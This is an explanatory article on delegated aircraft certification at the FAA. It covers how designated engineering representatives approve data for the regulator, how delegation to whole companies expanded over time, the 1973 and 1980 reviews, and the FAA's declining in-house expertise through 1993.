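# Delegated certification and industry dependence in aviation safety authorities

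## What aircraft certification involves

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government authority decides whether an aircraft's design meets the safety rules, whether the manufacturer can reproduce the design reliably, and whether each finished aircraft is fit to fly. Certifying a new airliner takes several years. The manufacturer does most of the work. It plans and runs the tests, does the calculations, and employs many of the engineers who check the results on the authority's behalf.

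In the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress created under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. Its predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, had certified aircraft since 1940, while a separate body, the Civil Aeronautics Board, wrote the rules. The FAA took over both jobs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began work in 2003 and approves aircraft designs for the whole EU. National authorities used to approve designs, and they still issue the certificates for individual aircraft.

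### From application to delivery

The design rules for a new American airliner are in part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, and the date of the manufacturer's application determines which version applies. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order its staff follow on such projects, calls the agreed list of rules the "certification basis". If the airliner has a new kind of feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules for that one project. It did this for small aeroplanes with composite primary structures in the 1980s, and in 1993 it moved the requirements into the ordinary rules. It can also accept a different solution that gives an equivalent level of safety, or grant an exemption.

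The manufacturer submits a certification plan with its application. For each rule, the plan explains how the manufacturer will show that the design complies, whether by ground test, flight test, analysis, or similarity to something the FAA has already approved. The plan also names the designated engineering representatives (DERs) who will work on the project. A DER is an individual engineer, often employed by the manufacturer, whom the FAA appoints to approve technical data on its behalf.

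FAA staff then choose what to examine themselves. Their workloads limit them to what the order calls "a small fraction of the whole". They must deal directly with new rules, unusual findings and anything critical to safety. They may leave the rest to designees, the private people and organisations the FAA authorises to act for it. FAA staff accept some of the designees' findings without seeing them, may review others, and have instructions not to tell the manufacturer which are which.

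The analyses and tests come next. The manufacturer flies the aircraft first and reports the results. Once the FAA is satisfied with the report, it issues a type inspection authorization, which allows the official flight tests to begin. FAA pilots then repeat some of the manufacturer's flights. The manufacturer and the FAA carry out some evaluations together. Boeing's *Shaking it up* (2026) describes one for the 777-9, in which Boeing and FAA pilots worked through checklists and read the flight-deck displays under vibration like that after an engine blade breaks loose.

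The type certificate is the authority's approval of the design. The FAA issues it once the applicant has shown that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA has found that it complies and has no unsafe features. The last condition lets the agency refuse a design that satisfies every written rule but is still dangerous.

To mass-produce an aircraft, a manufacturer needs a production certificate as well as a type certificate. The production certificate depends on the manufacturer's organisation and quality system. The manufacturer may apply for both certificates at once, but it cannot receive the production certificate first. Each aircraft it builds then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. This last certificate is needed because a well-designed aircraft can still have a badly fitted part. Once an airliner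 has it, the manufacturer can deliver it to the customer.

### Showing and finding compliance

The applicant *shows* that a design meets a rule, and the authority, or someone acting for it, *finds* that it does. Wing strength is a convenient example because the rule is short and the test is easy to picture.

The limit load is the greatest load a structure is expected to meet in service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies a safety factor of 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must carry for at least three seconds without failing. *Type Certification and Rule Making*, part of a 1980 National Academies report on the FAA, divides the proof of a structure's strength into four steps. The manufacturer works out the loads, designs a structure to carry them, shows there is enough margin by analysing every conceivable way the structure could fail, and confirms the result by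 test.

Errors can enter the test's paperwork at several steps. The manufacturer writes a test plan with a step-by-step procedure and pass/fail criteria, and the FAA approves it. An inspector checks that the test wing matches the drawings, because results from a different wing would not apply to the design being certified. A witness with FAA authority watches at least the critical portions and signs a record that the team followed the plan. Afterwards the manufacturer writes a compliance report, using the evidence to argue that the wing meets the rule. These steps are all part of showing compliance, which is separate from the finding of compliance, the judgement that the manufacturer's argument holds.

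Boeing tested the 777's wings on 14 January 1995. Aviation Week reported that they bent about 25 feet each before they snapped under a load of 500,000 pounds. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* puts the breaking point at 154 percent of the maximum expected load, four percentage points above the 150 percent required. The small margin is reasonable because a wing that held to 200 percent would be heavier than it needed to be.

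A wing can survive a load test before anyone has shown that it complies with the regulations, as the 787's did. In 2010 Boeing loaded that aircraft's wings to 150 percent, again bending them about 25 feet. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2010) reported positive initial results, but added that the test could not count as a success until engineers had done more analysis and review. A Boeing vice president on the 787 programme had told Air & Space's *Then & Now* that certification rests on "analysis supported by test". The test covers one way of loading the wing and gives people a reason to trust the calculations that cover the many others.

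So whoever makes the finding has to judge a model that the applicant built. The FAA keeps no list of approved computer codes or standard formulas for such models. It approves the data, and the applicant must show in each case that the data are valid. The person making the finding may also be a colleague of the people who showed this, because the same order lets a designee perform nearly any duty of an FAA engineer or inspector unless the order reserves that duty for the FAA.

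### System safety assessment

Engineers can test a wing by loading it until it breaks, but a modern flight-control system can enter too many states to list, let alone test. For systems of this kind, the rules require a system safety assessment. The applicant identifies the ways the aircraft's systems can fail, classifies each failure condition by its effect, and shows that conditions with worse effects are less likely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out four classes of hazard, plus a class of failures with no safety effect, which has no probability requirement.

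| Class | Effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; crew actions well within their abilities | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; crew may be unable to do their tasks fully; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
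| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The probability is a fleet average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole life of all aircraft of the type by their total flying hours. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would then be expected to occur 0.06 times, so it will probably never happen to any of them. For the two strictest classes, "about" means that the FAA will consider a result within a factor of three of the figure.

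In addition to the numerical limits, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers therefore rely on redundancy, which also makes the numerical limits easier to meet. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is comfortably within the limit.

But if one channel can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed reaches about 1 in 100 by the end of each interval. The chance of losing both channels in a given hour is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. The FAA calls such hidden faults latent failures. Applicants must eliminate the significant ones where practical. One acceptable method for the rest is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the undetected time below 1 in 1,000, which for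 this channel would mean a check every 100 hours.

The probability targets are less objective than they look. The FAA introduced them in guidance in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement, and it still treats a calculation that meets the target as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. The severity classification that precedes the calculation is also a judgement, and it determines how deep the analysis has to go. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so the analysis may assume that pilots respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the response does not overload them. Boeing relied on such an assumption for the 737 MAX, the airliner involved in crashes in 2018 and 2019. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* rule (August 2024) standardised the criteria for these assessments across an airliner's systems, including flight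 controls and engines.

### The scale of the work

The best-known figures for the size of the task come from the National Academies in 1980. An FAA team certifying a new transport aircraft had 20 to 30 professionals, most of whom had other duties. Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its new 767 at the peak of design. Lockheed estimated that certifying a wide-body aircraft would require submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes, 2,000 engineering reports and 200 vendor reports, and carrying out about 80 major ground tests and 1,600 hours of test flying.

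Those are the companies' own estimates, and a gap in headcount is expected because design takes more work than checking, but the ratio was still between 130 and 200 to one. If a large FAA team of 30 had divided up Lockheed's drawings and done nothing else, spending ten minutes on each, the review would have taken most of a working year. Ten minutes is far too little time to check the stress calculation behind a drawing.

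### Delegation, dependence and capture

Critics of this arrangement often run together three different things.

Delegation is the legal and revocable transfer of a certification task from the authority to a private person or organisation. It is documented in statutes, appointments, lists of functions and signatures on findings. The FAA cites a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), as its power to delegate and its limited resources as the reason, and it remains responsible for overseeing its designees. The documents also list retained functions, which the authority keeps for its own staff. In 1980 these included all test proposals, all fault-type safety analyses and the witnessing of all major tests. Under the 2023 order, an FAA engineer who cannot attend a test may authorise a DER to witness it. Limited resources do not explain every such shift. In a 2017 guide, the FAA and industry made "progressively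 less direct involvement of the FAA" in applicants' compliance work a policy goal.

An authority is dependent when it cannot perform or judge the work without the regulated firm's people, data or access. Dependence can outlast delegation. If the FAA cancelled every DER appointment, it would still need Boeing's drawings, load model and test wing. Evidence of dependence has to come from what the authority's staff can do, which is harder to establish than who signed what. The National Academies committee found that FAA staff gave most of the designees' reports "only a cursory review". That alone could mean a shortage of time, but the committee doubted that the staff could have judged the reports for much of the design work even with enough time. Dependence can also vary widely by task. In flight testing, the committee thought the two sides "more evenly matched".

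An authority is captured when its decisions serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Evidence of capture has to come from those decisions and the reasons for them, for example when managers overrule their own engineers in a firm's favour and can give no technical grounds. A DER who answers to both the FAA and an employer has a conflict of interest. That is a reason to watch the DER closely, but it does not establish capture, because the FAA may still be willing to refuse the employer.

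Even cases that suggest capture are hard to interpret. Around 1980, one regional FAA office proposed applying an amended rule on stopping distances retroactively to a manufacturer, while another office chose not to do this with other manufacturers. Boeing and Douglas were both resisting the rule, each arguing that it would help the other's aircraft. An office that spares its local manufacturer looks captured, but the committee blamed the FAA's regional structure, in which separate offices interpreted the same rules differently. It also thought this structure encouraged "too close alliance with any one manufacturer". Distinguishing inconsistency from favouritism would require a record of why each office decided as it did.

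## How manufacturers' engineers came to act for the regulator

The American government relied on manufacturers' employees before it had a formal way of appointing them. The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) let the Secretary of Commerce accept reports on aircraft from qualified employees of the manufacturers or owners. The Secretary could also let qualified private persons, instead of the department's staff, examine aircraft already in service. Accepting employees' reports was not quite delegation, because the Secretary still rated the aircraft's airworthiness.

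The first designees were doctors. According to an FAA chronology, the government appointed 50 of them as aviation medical examiners in 1927. They examined pilots, so they did not have to please a manufacturer. Congress considered how to bring the private sector into certification when it passed the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*. In 1940, the Civil Aeronautics Administration appointed the first designated engineering representatives (DERs) and the first manufacturing inspection representatives, who check what the factory builds.

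Congress clarified the language on designees in 1950. One reason quoted in the chronology is that the "FAA was clearly in need of private sector expertise" to keep pace with the industry. The FAA did not exist until 1958, so those words must have been written years later.

The modern system rests on section 314 of the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The section allowed the Administrator, who heads the FAA, to delegate to any properly qualified private person the examination, inspection and testing required before a certificate is issued, and even the issuing of the certificate, according to the FAA's paraphrase in a 1993 notice setting up its *Delegation Systems Working Group*. A second part covered applications for reconsideration. The FAA wrote the detailed rules for designees into part 183 of its regulations in 1962. Section 314 became 49 U.S.C. 44702(d) when Congress reorganised the statute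 in the 1990s. The FAA noted in its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) that this did not substantively change the Administrator's power. The Administrator can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason.

### Becoming a DER

There are two kinds of designated engineering representative (DER). A company DER normally approves data only for their employer, while a consultant DER can work for any client. One engineer may hold both appointments, which the FAA makes separately.

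Under the FAA's *Designee Management Policy* (2025), a company that needs another company DER starts the process by telling the local FAA office. The office must agree that the FAA has a need too, and that it can manage one more designee. The engineer then applies, with a statement from the company vouching for his or her technical competence and integrity. For a consultant DER, the FAA starts the selection itself, from a pool of applicants who already meet the minimum qualifications.

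Those qualifications include eight years of increasingly responsible engineering work and significant experience of dealing directly with the FAA. A degree can replace up to four of the eight years. Each applicant needs three technical references and three character references, but the same three people can provide both. Some specialties have further requirements. A flight test pilot, for example, normally needs 2,000 hours as pilot in command of aeroplanes and 100 hours of relevant experimental test flying.

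An FAA engineer reviews the application first. If the engineer favours it, a panel of at least two people compares the applicant's record with the criteria, and either interviews the applicant or writes down why it did not need to. The panel can recommend appointing the applicant, appointing them with less authority than they wanted, or rejecting them. The official in charge has to follow the recommendation.

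The FAA then briefs the new DER. Two of its instructions can conflict. DERs must tell the FAA immediately if company managers press them to approve data they think they should not approve. They should also use their full authority, and explain why if they do not. The second instruction saves the FAA work, which is the purpose of having DERs, but it also discourages a DER who has doubts from referring a hard question to the FAA.

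### What a DER can approve

The FAA appoints each DER in a technical field, such as structures, engines or flight testing, and lists the functions and parts of the aircraft that the appointment covers. A structures DER might need extra qualifications to have authority over fatigue analysis. The DER needs the FAA's agreement before using any of this authority on a certification project, usually in the delegation plan within the project's certification plan.

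Some decisions are off limits to every DER. The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) reserves for the agency the choice of which rules apply to a design, as well as special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety. A DER also cannot interpret an unclear regulation, declare an aircraft unsafe or issue a type certificate. (The statute would allow the FAA to delegate the issuing of type certificates, and it has given that power to some organisations, but never to individuals.)

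Below that level, the boundary between delegated and retained work is less firm. Earlier editions of the handbook listed in an appendix the tasks that the FAA typically kept for itself in each field. The 2017 edition dropped the appendix, and FAA offices now decide what to keep according to the risk of the task, the particular DER and the project as a whole. The FAA still usually approves plans for testing novel materials and techniques. The new approach lets an office concentrate on the most important work, but without a standard list, outsiders have more difficulty checking where the boundary lies.

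### From data to signature

When the manufacturer's engineers produce, say, a stress report on a wing fitting, the DER reviews it against the relevant rules. The DER must follow the same procedures as an FAA engineer. Other engineers may help, but the DER takes responsibility for the result.

According to the FAA's draft of a new *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook*, an FAA engineer may give a submission anything from a glance to a complete evaluation, depending partly on how much the agency trusts the applicant and the designees. The draft requires a DER, however, to review all the relevant data every time. So for many delegated findings, the DER may be the only person who reads the whole file on the government's behalf.

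If the data comply, the DER signs FAA Form 8110-3, the only way a DER can approve technical data. Signing a company drawing does not count as FAA approval. The form identifies the documents and the rules they satisfy, and the DER marks whether he or she is approving the data or only recommending approval. Each form covers only the data it lists, not the whole design, and the FAA relies on many such forms when it decides whether to issue the type certificate.

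There is no official procedure for rescinding a signed form. If a DER discovers an error during the project, the DER, the manufacturer and the FAA try to correct it before going further. If the FAA has already issued the certificate, the DER must contact the FAA office that manages it, and that office then takes the matter up with the manufacturer.

### Supervision and removal

Each DER has a managing specialist, an FAA engineer who supervises the DER's work. The specialist and other FAA engineers on a project can watch the DER at work, for instance during a flight test, or review a sample of what the DER has submitted. The FAA generally sets no interval for these checks, but it requires an overall evaluation within a year of appointment and, if the result is satisfactory, another every 12 months.

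The FAA's database holds the signed forms but not the evidence behind them. For a company DER, the company keeps that evidence, and the FAA has to ask for it. An FAA engineer can therefore count a DER's approvals from the office, but depends on the company's files to judge whether they were right.

The FAA can remove a DER for poor work, dishonesty or misconduct. It investigates, gives the DER 15 days to respond, and convenes a three-person review panel. The panel includes the official responsible for the appointment, who then makes the final decision. The FAA can also end an appointment without fault by the DER, because it no longer needs the person or can no longer manage the appointment, for example when FAA staff lack "the technical skills and knowledge to oversee the designee". This last rule is sensible, since delegating without competent supervision is close to giving the power away.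 But the FAA uses designees partly because it lacks that expertise, so an office that applied the rule strictly might lose the DERs it most needed.

### The conflict of interest

When designees perform a delegated function, they are "legally distinct" from their employers, as the FAA put it in 2005. They represent the FAA Administrator and must follow the Administrator's policies. In every other respect, a company designated engineering representative (DER) is an ordinary employee whose salary and promotion depend on the firm seeking the approval.

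The company has much control over the appointment of a designated engineering representative (DER). It proposes the DER, and the appointment ends if the DER leaves the company. It can also ask the FAA to record a "voluntary surrender" of the appointment, a process that a company DER cannot start alone. A DER who falls out with the company could therefore lose both the job and the designation, whereas one who offends the FAA may lose only the designation.

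The FAA's safeguards are mostly rules about the DER's position in the company. The DER must have adequate time for the work and report to a manager senior enough to protect it from pressure from other parts of the company. The position should not create "any significant conflict of interest". Read literally, this would exclude every company employee, so the FAA presumably means something narrower, such as an executive being responsible for both the schedule and the approvals. It also warns that promoting a DER to an executive or lead role may require closer supervision.

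The handbook forbids anyone to pressure a DER into approving data that the DER thinks do not comply or has not had time to review. It also says that DERs are not federal employees, that the government will not protect them from lawsuits over their findings, and that company DERs should ask their employers about their indemnification policies. A company DER may therefore have to rely on the employer for legal protection even when acting for the FAA.

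Consultants have a different conflict of interest, because a client who dislikes their answers can hire someone else next time. But Gary Leff, in an article reproduced in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, points out that consultants often do not depend on one employer and need to stay on good terms with the FAA. That seems right, except for consultants who get most of their income from one manufacturer.

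This arrangement makes a DER's independence depend on the employer's restraint, and the FAA may not hear of pressure unless the DER reports it. None of this shows that DERs usually favour their employers. An engineer's professional pride and fear of a crash may outweigh the pressure, and the DER may know the design better than any outsider could.

### Delegation to whole companies

In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Administration began giving authority to companies as a whole, under a scheme called the Delegation Option Authorization. That date comes from the FAA's chronology, and the agency's 2005 account also places the scheme in the 1950s. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the start at 1965. The FAA recodified its design regulations that year, which may explain the difference.

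The scheme was open to makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but not to makers of airliners. The manufacturer told the FAA which features of a new aircraft differed from earlier models, and the FAA chose which tests of those features to witness or perform. The manufacturer could do most or all of the other tests and certify the results. A board of FAA and company specialists discussed the programme and resolved problems. At its final meeting the board inspected the aircraft, and the FAA then issued the type certificate, relying largely on the manufacturer's statement that the aircraft complied. The FAA audited the company's records periodically.

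Similar schemes followed for companies that modify and repair aircraft. The table lists the main expansions after 1950 and the FAA's stated reason for each.

| First appointments | Scheme | What it allowed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | Delegation Option Authorization | Makers of small aircraft, engines and propellers test their products and certify the results | The agency's limited resources; the makers' own experience |
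| 1965 | Designated Alteration Station | Airlines, repair stations and manufacturers approve modifications to existing designs | Delays in FAA approvals |
| 1978 | Special Federal Aviation Regulation 36 | Airlines and repair stations develop and use data for major repairs without FAA approval of the data | Delegated organisations could already approve data for major alterations, but not for repairs |
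| 1983 | Designated airworthiness representative | Individuals and organisations perform more of the work of issuing airworthiness certificates | Frees FAA staff for other safety work |

The FAA also observes that each time it expanded the programme, it promised faster service and lower costs to the government in its notices. The reason in the 1950 clarification was different: expertise was scarce. If the FAA delegated work only to save time, Congress could in principle fund more staff and the agency could take the work back. If only the firms have the necessary knowledge, more funding will not bring it into the agency quickly. The FAA gave both kinds of reason over the years without saying how much each mattered, so it is hard to tell from the official justifications when the agency stopped delegating for convenience and came to depend on the firms.

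In 2009 the FAA ended the 1956, 1965 and 1978 schemes and appointed the first organizations under the single programme that replaced them, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

### The 1973 dispute

By the early 1970s the company schemes had attracted suspicion in Congress. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Activities Subcommittee, wrote to GAO in January 1972 that he had "fragmentary information of very serious import". He thought manufacturers might have grossly abused their authority to certify their own aircraft, and he asked GAO to audit the records.

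At a hearing in 1973, Brooks said that "the regulated are regulating themselves" and that this needed exceptionally critical oversight. The FAA Administrator replied that in the law Congress had recognised a "practical necessity", because certification was too complex to administer without the private sector's technical abilities. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, said that, with one exception, the delegation problems his agency had seen were too isolated to support general conclusions. He said the problems generally lay in how the FAA had implemented the programme rather than in the concept.

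The three men disagreed less than they seemed to in the exchange. Brooks was calling for oversight of how delegation was carried out. The Administrator argued that delegation was necessary, which does not bear on how well the FAA was supervising its delegates. It is harder to say whether an agency that delegates because it lacks people and knowledge can supervise the delegates properly.

GAO's review for Brooks covered selected makers of light aircraft (propeller-driven, up to 12,500 pounds) to which the FAA had delegated certification tasks. GAO traced the history of several design weaknesses. It generally chose aircraft with known handling problems, so the review cannot show how often delegated certification failed, or whether the FAA would have done better alone. Most of the aircraft had gone through delegated certification, but some had design weaknesses even though the government had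 reviewed the data or taken part in the design and testing.

Two of the cases give a sense of the delays:

- One manufacturer learned in 1961 that certain manoeuvres could starve an engine of fuel. The FAA first recorded the problem in 1965 and required warning placards in 1968. The manufacturer offered a modification kit in 1972, and owners did not have to install it.
- Another manufacturer found stall and spin problems in a prototype in 1962 and only partly fixed them. In 1964 FAA regional officials indicated that the aircraft did not comply with the regulations. The FAA then debated the question for years, and approved a design modification in 1970.

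In both cases, more time passed after the FAA recorded the problem than before. This supports the NTSB chairman's view, since the FAA had kept the power to order repairs or ground an aircraft. GAO found that the FAA generally did not require a correction until strong evidence had accumulated from accidents and incidents. The manufacturers told GAO that more FAA involvement in certification would not have changed their response to some of the problems or made it earlier.

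But GAO also found faults in the delegation itself. The regulations were general, and the manufacturer was the first to interpret them. If the FAA disagreed, the dispute might not surface until the aircraft was in service and changes had become expensive. FAA field offices added that they took little part in development, so they did not know the aircraft well when they later had to assess it. Delegation was therefore making the agency more dependent on manufacturers. GAO also recorded a counterargument, that staff who had stayed out of an aircraft's development could review it more independently afterwards. This has some merit, because people dislike finding fault with a design they helped approve, but it assumes that the staff know enough to find the fault.

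A consultant to the Department of Transportation had reached a similar conclusion in April 1972. He thought objective flight testing could detect handling deficiencies in light aircraft, and that a manufacturer's test pilot would very rarely insist on the best possible handling without pressure from a critical user. He wanted the FAA or another independent organisation to do the test flying.

GAO thought delegation had worthwhile advantages for both sides and did not recommend ending it. It recommended that the FAA take full part in flight tests and other critical tests before certifying a new or modified light aircraft, track manufacturers' difficulties in interpreting the rules, and give its regional offices criteria for judging how serious defects were and getting them fixed. FAA officials said they had already begun to get more involved because aircraft technology and the rules were changing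 quickly.

In a 1993 notice, the FAA proposed wider delegation, saying it had met no significant difficulties to suggest that delegated organisations' approvals were less safe or of lower quality than its own. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the two sets of approvals would be, because an agency that reviews only a sample of its designees' work will not see all their mistakes.

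## How the FAA's own expertise fell behind

The FAA once employed engineers whom the rest of aeronautics treated as authorities. The National Academies' *Improving Aircraft Safety*, published in 1980, gives the example of Scanlan and Rosenbaum, two agency employees who wrote one of the earliest books on flutter, a vibration in which a flexing wing or tail draws energy from the passing air and which can break an aircraft apart in seconds.

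In its 1980 report, the committee said the agency had lost this standing, partly because of a generational change. Many government engineers had grown up with the industry and developed their judgement by working on one new design after another. They were beginning to retire, and their successors expected fewer fundamental problems and less chance to innovate. The committee thought many other regulatory agencies had the same trouble as they aged.

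### The 1980 review

On 25 May 1979 an engine tore away from the wing of an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The FAA grounded US DC-10s for 37 days, and the government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review how the agency certified airliners. According to an Air Current article comparing the DC-10 and 737 MAX groundings, 13 experts led by George Low, formerly of NASA, had six months to complete the review.

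The committee called the designee system "not only appropriate but indispensable" and recommended keeping it, even though it also found that the industry's engineers were more competent and more up to date than the FAA's, especially in type certification.

It expected FAA staff to know somewhat less about detailed design than company engineers, who work on the design every day. It was more worried that senior FAA staff could not judge the major decisions. In composite structures, avionics, active control systems and new aerodynamic shapes, the agency was behind the firms whose proposals it had to approve.

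The committee credited the satisfactory state of aircraft designs largely to the companies' proficiency and to the designees, who typically had 15 to 20 years' experience. The FAA staff contributed mostly by requiring company engineers to explain their work, which helped the engineers check that they had not overlooked anything important. A company could get much of this benefit from any attentive audience.

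If FAA staff were so far behind, they could not easily tell whether a designee had favoured the employer. The committee gave four reasons for thinking that conflicts of interest were nevertheless in check:

- Engineers want to keep a reputation for integrity.
- Manufacturers need a safe product, and their designees were senior engineers who would mostly have done the same reviews for the company anyway.
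- Designees worked under the supervision of FAA staff.
- The FAA kept the most critical decisions and approvals for itself.

The committee's case for trusting the designees rested on professional pride, commercial interest, FAA supervision and the decisions the FAA kept for itself. The last two depend on the FAA's competence, because a supervisor who cannot follow an analysis is unlikely to notice its errors. The committee's criticism of the FAA's staff therefore weakened half of its case, unless the FAA improved.

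In 1980, the FAA retained functions including test proposals, fault-type safety analyses and the witnessing of major tests. It also retained the regulations and analytical criteria for each project, the major design philosophy affecting safety, major flight testing, safety problems in service and the aircraft flight manual.

### Causes and a proposed cure

Some of the causes were mundane, such as vacancies and competing work. The regional office responsible for Douglas and Lockheed had run for nearly a year with many posts empty, including those of the director, deputy director and chief engineer. During that time it finished certifying one airliner and worked on another. In the two regions that handled new airliners, engineers spent 60 to 75 percent of their time on other work, such as modifications to existing jets and reports of problems in service. Nine months after the Chicago crash,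 nobody had formally briefed the engineers in the region that oversaw Boeing on the technical issues the crash raised.

The National Academies committee also blamed civil service rules that held back specialists who did not manage people, too little money for training, and the high cost of living in Los Angeles. Air traffic control competed with certification for new posts. Some staff feared that their supervisors would not support them if they went beyond the letter of a regulation. Better training would not have solved that last problem, because even an expert may keep quiet if they expect to be overruled.

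The committee's main remedy was a central engineering organisation, which it suggested putting next to a government aeronautical research centre. The organisation would start with 20 to 30 specialists and, over five to seven years, take in half to three-quarters of the FAA's 318 aerospace engineers and 50 test pilots, or roughly 180 to 280 people. Its members would write the design rules and make the key decisions on new aircraft, while regional engineers continued to deal with applicants and designees day to day.

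The committee also wanted teams of these specialists to review each design at a few milestones, while it could still be changed. They would question the basic concepts and examine a small sample of the data, rather than take a cursory look at designees' reports near the end of a project. A small staff can work this way, but only if its members know which questions to ask.

The committee cited the nuclear submarine and ballistic missile programmes as evidence that the government could attract such people. The comparison somewhat overstates the FAA's appeal, because those programmes gave engineers something new to build, and many good engineers prefer that to checking other people's work.

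The FAA already had a smaller plan, announced in October 1979, to recruit "national resource specialists", in-house experts in fields such as advanced materials and aeroelasticity, which includes flutter.

### The position in 1993

Thirteen years later, Mead (1993), in *Aircraft Certification*, told a House subcommittee that the FAA had not fundamentally changed its approach. Kenneth Mead directed GAO's work on transportation. He gave figures for the people who certified new transport aircraft designs:

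| | 1980 | 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designees | 299 | 1,287 |
| FAA engineers and test pilots | 89 | 117 |
| Designees per FAA engineer or pilot | 3.4 | 11.0 |

Over the 12 years, the number of FAA engineers and pilots grew by 28, while the number of designees they oversee grew by 988, or about 35 for each added engineer or pilot.

The designees were also doing a larger share of the work. FAA staff estimated that they had delegated 70 to 75 percent of certification activities in the early 1980s. An internal study put the figure at 95 percent for the Boeing 747-400, which the FAA certified in 1989. The agency's own share had fallen from at least a quarter to a twentieth, so FAA staff were also doing less work in absolute terms unless the total had grown at least fivefold within the decade. Boeing estimated that the work of certifying a new design had grown by up to five times, but over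 the longer period since the late 1950s.

The earlier percentage is uncertain, though. According to The Air Current, John Newhouse's 1982 book on the airliner business, *The Sporty Game*, said that manufacturers already did 94 percent of the approval work. If Newhouse was right, their share hardly rose. He and the FAA staff may have been counting different things.

The change in which work the FAA kept for its own staff is better evidence. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the report behind the testimony, found that FAA staff no longer carried out critical activities such as approving test plans and analyses of hypothetical system failures. In 1980 the FAA had reserved both kinds of approval entirely for its own staff, and the committee had relied on this when it endorsed the designee system.

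Staff gave up some of this work because they lacked expertise rather than time. The FAA's engineers did not understand the 747-400's flight management system, a computer system that runs the navigation and monitors how other systems are performing, so they delegated approval of the whole system to Boeing's designees. The internal study found that the engineers did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or to verify that it complied. They had minimal knowledge of ten other systems, including the brakes, and delegated key analyses of those systems that the FAA had kept for itself on earlier projects.

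In 1989 another internal review concluded that the FAA was already delegating as much as it could properly manage. The agency did not act on the review's concerns, Mead testified, and over the next few years it added about 90 designees a year and three staff.

### Specialists, training and turnover

The national resource specialists were supposed to fill such gaps. The FAA had determined that it needed 23, but authorised only 11 posts and had filled eight by 1993. It said it could not attract qualified people. As a result, some of the eight were covering several fields.

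Certification engineers did not have to consult the specialists. One specialist heard from an industry contact that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out crack stoppers, devices on the fuselage skin that prevent cracks from growing to an unsafe size. He intervened, and by his account Boeing began reviewing its testing procedures in this area. The FAA engineer on the project had not asked for help because she believed there was no problem, which is a weakness of any system where experts are consulted only when someone suspects one.

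The FAA's training was also inadequate. Project Smart, a 1987 FAA study, found that the certification workforce was three to five years behind developments in industry and recommended a formal training programme with annual requirements. Officials said they lacked the budget for it. Between fiscal years 1990 and 1992, only one of the 12 engineers who approved aircraft software in the Seattle and Los Angeles offices attended a software course. The 777, which depended on software to move its rudder and wing surfaces, was in development at the time.

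Experienced engineers were also leaving. The share of engineers in the Seattle office's systems and equipment branch with at least six years of FAA certification experience fell from 58 percent in 1987 to about 17 percent by April 1993. More than half of the engineers with primary responsibility for the 777 had never worked on a major certification project. FAA officials blamed the lack of a technical career path, because engineers had to leave the certification unit or the agency to be promoted. They planned to create a senior engineering grade by October 1994. Boeing officials told GAO that they had to educate a new set of FAA staff on each project.

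### How delegation can erode expertise

These problems can reinforce one another. An engineer learns how a system works and how it fails partly by arguing over its test plan and failure analysis. If the FAA delegates those tasks, the designee gets the experience. The next aircraft has a more advanced version of the system, which the FAA engineer is even less able to judge, so the FAA delegates more. The remaining work may also appeal less to good engineers, and when they leave, their replacements know less and depend on the designees from the start.

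The 747-400 study shows directly that a lack of skill led to delegation. It is harder to show that delegation caused the lack of skill. The 1989 review predicted that more delegation would reduce the FAA's understanding, but poor training and high turnover could have had the same effect without it. In one branch, the share of experienced staff fell from 58 to 17 percent in six years, a loss that would have caused problems even without delegation.

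The FAA also delegated work because of its workload, regardless of its staff's expertise. Boeing expected to submit twice as many test reports and analyses for the 777 as for the 747-400, and the FAA gave certification a lower priority than monitoring aircraft in service and writing rules.

Anthony Broderick, the FAA official in charge of regulation and certification, replied that GAO's auditors put too much emphasis on detailed scientific knowledge. He said it was far more important for FAA engineers to understand the regulations and how to comply with them, and that they "do not have to design airplanes" (quoted in McDermott, 1995, *Is The FAA Up To The Job?*, a Seattle Times investigation of the 777's certification).

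Checking a design takes less knowledge than creating it, as Broderick said, but the rules are often so general that an engineer has to understand the aircraft to decide whether it complies. Tom McSweeney, who headed the FAA's certification service, told McDermott that a rule might require an aircraft to be stable in some manoeuvre without defining "stable". The FAA's own study had also found that staff could not verify the flight management system's compliance, a skill Broderick considered essential.

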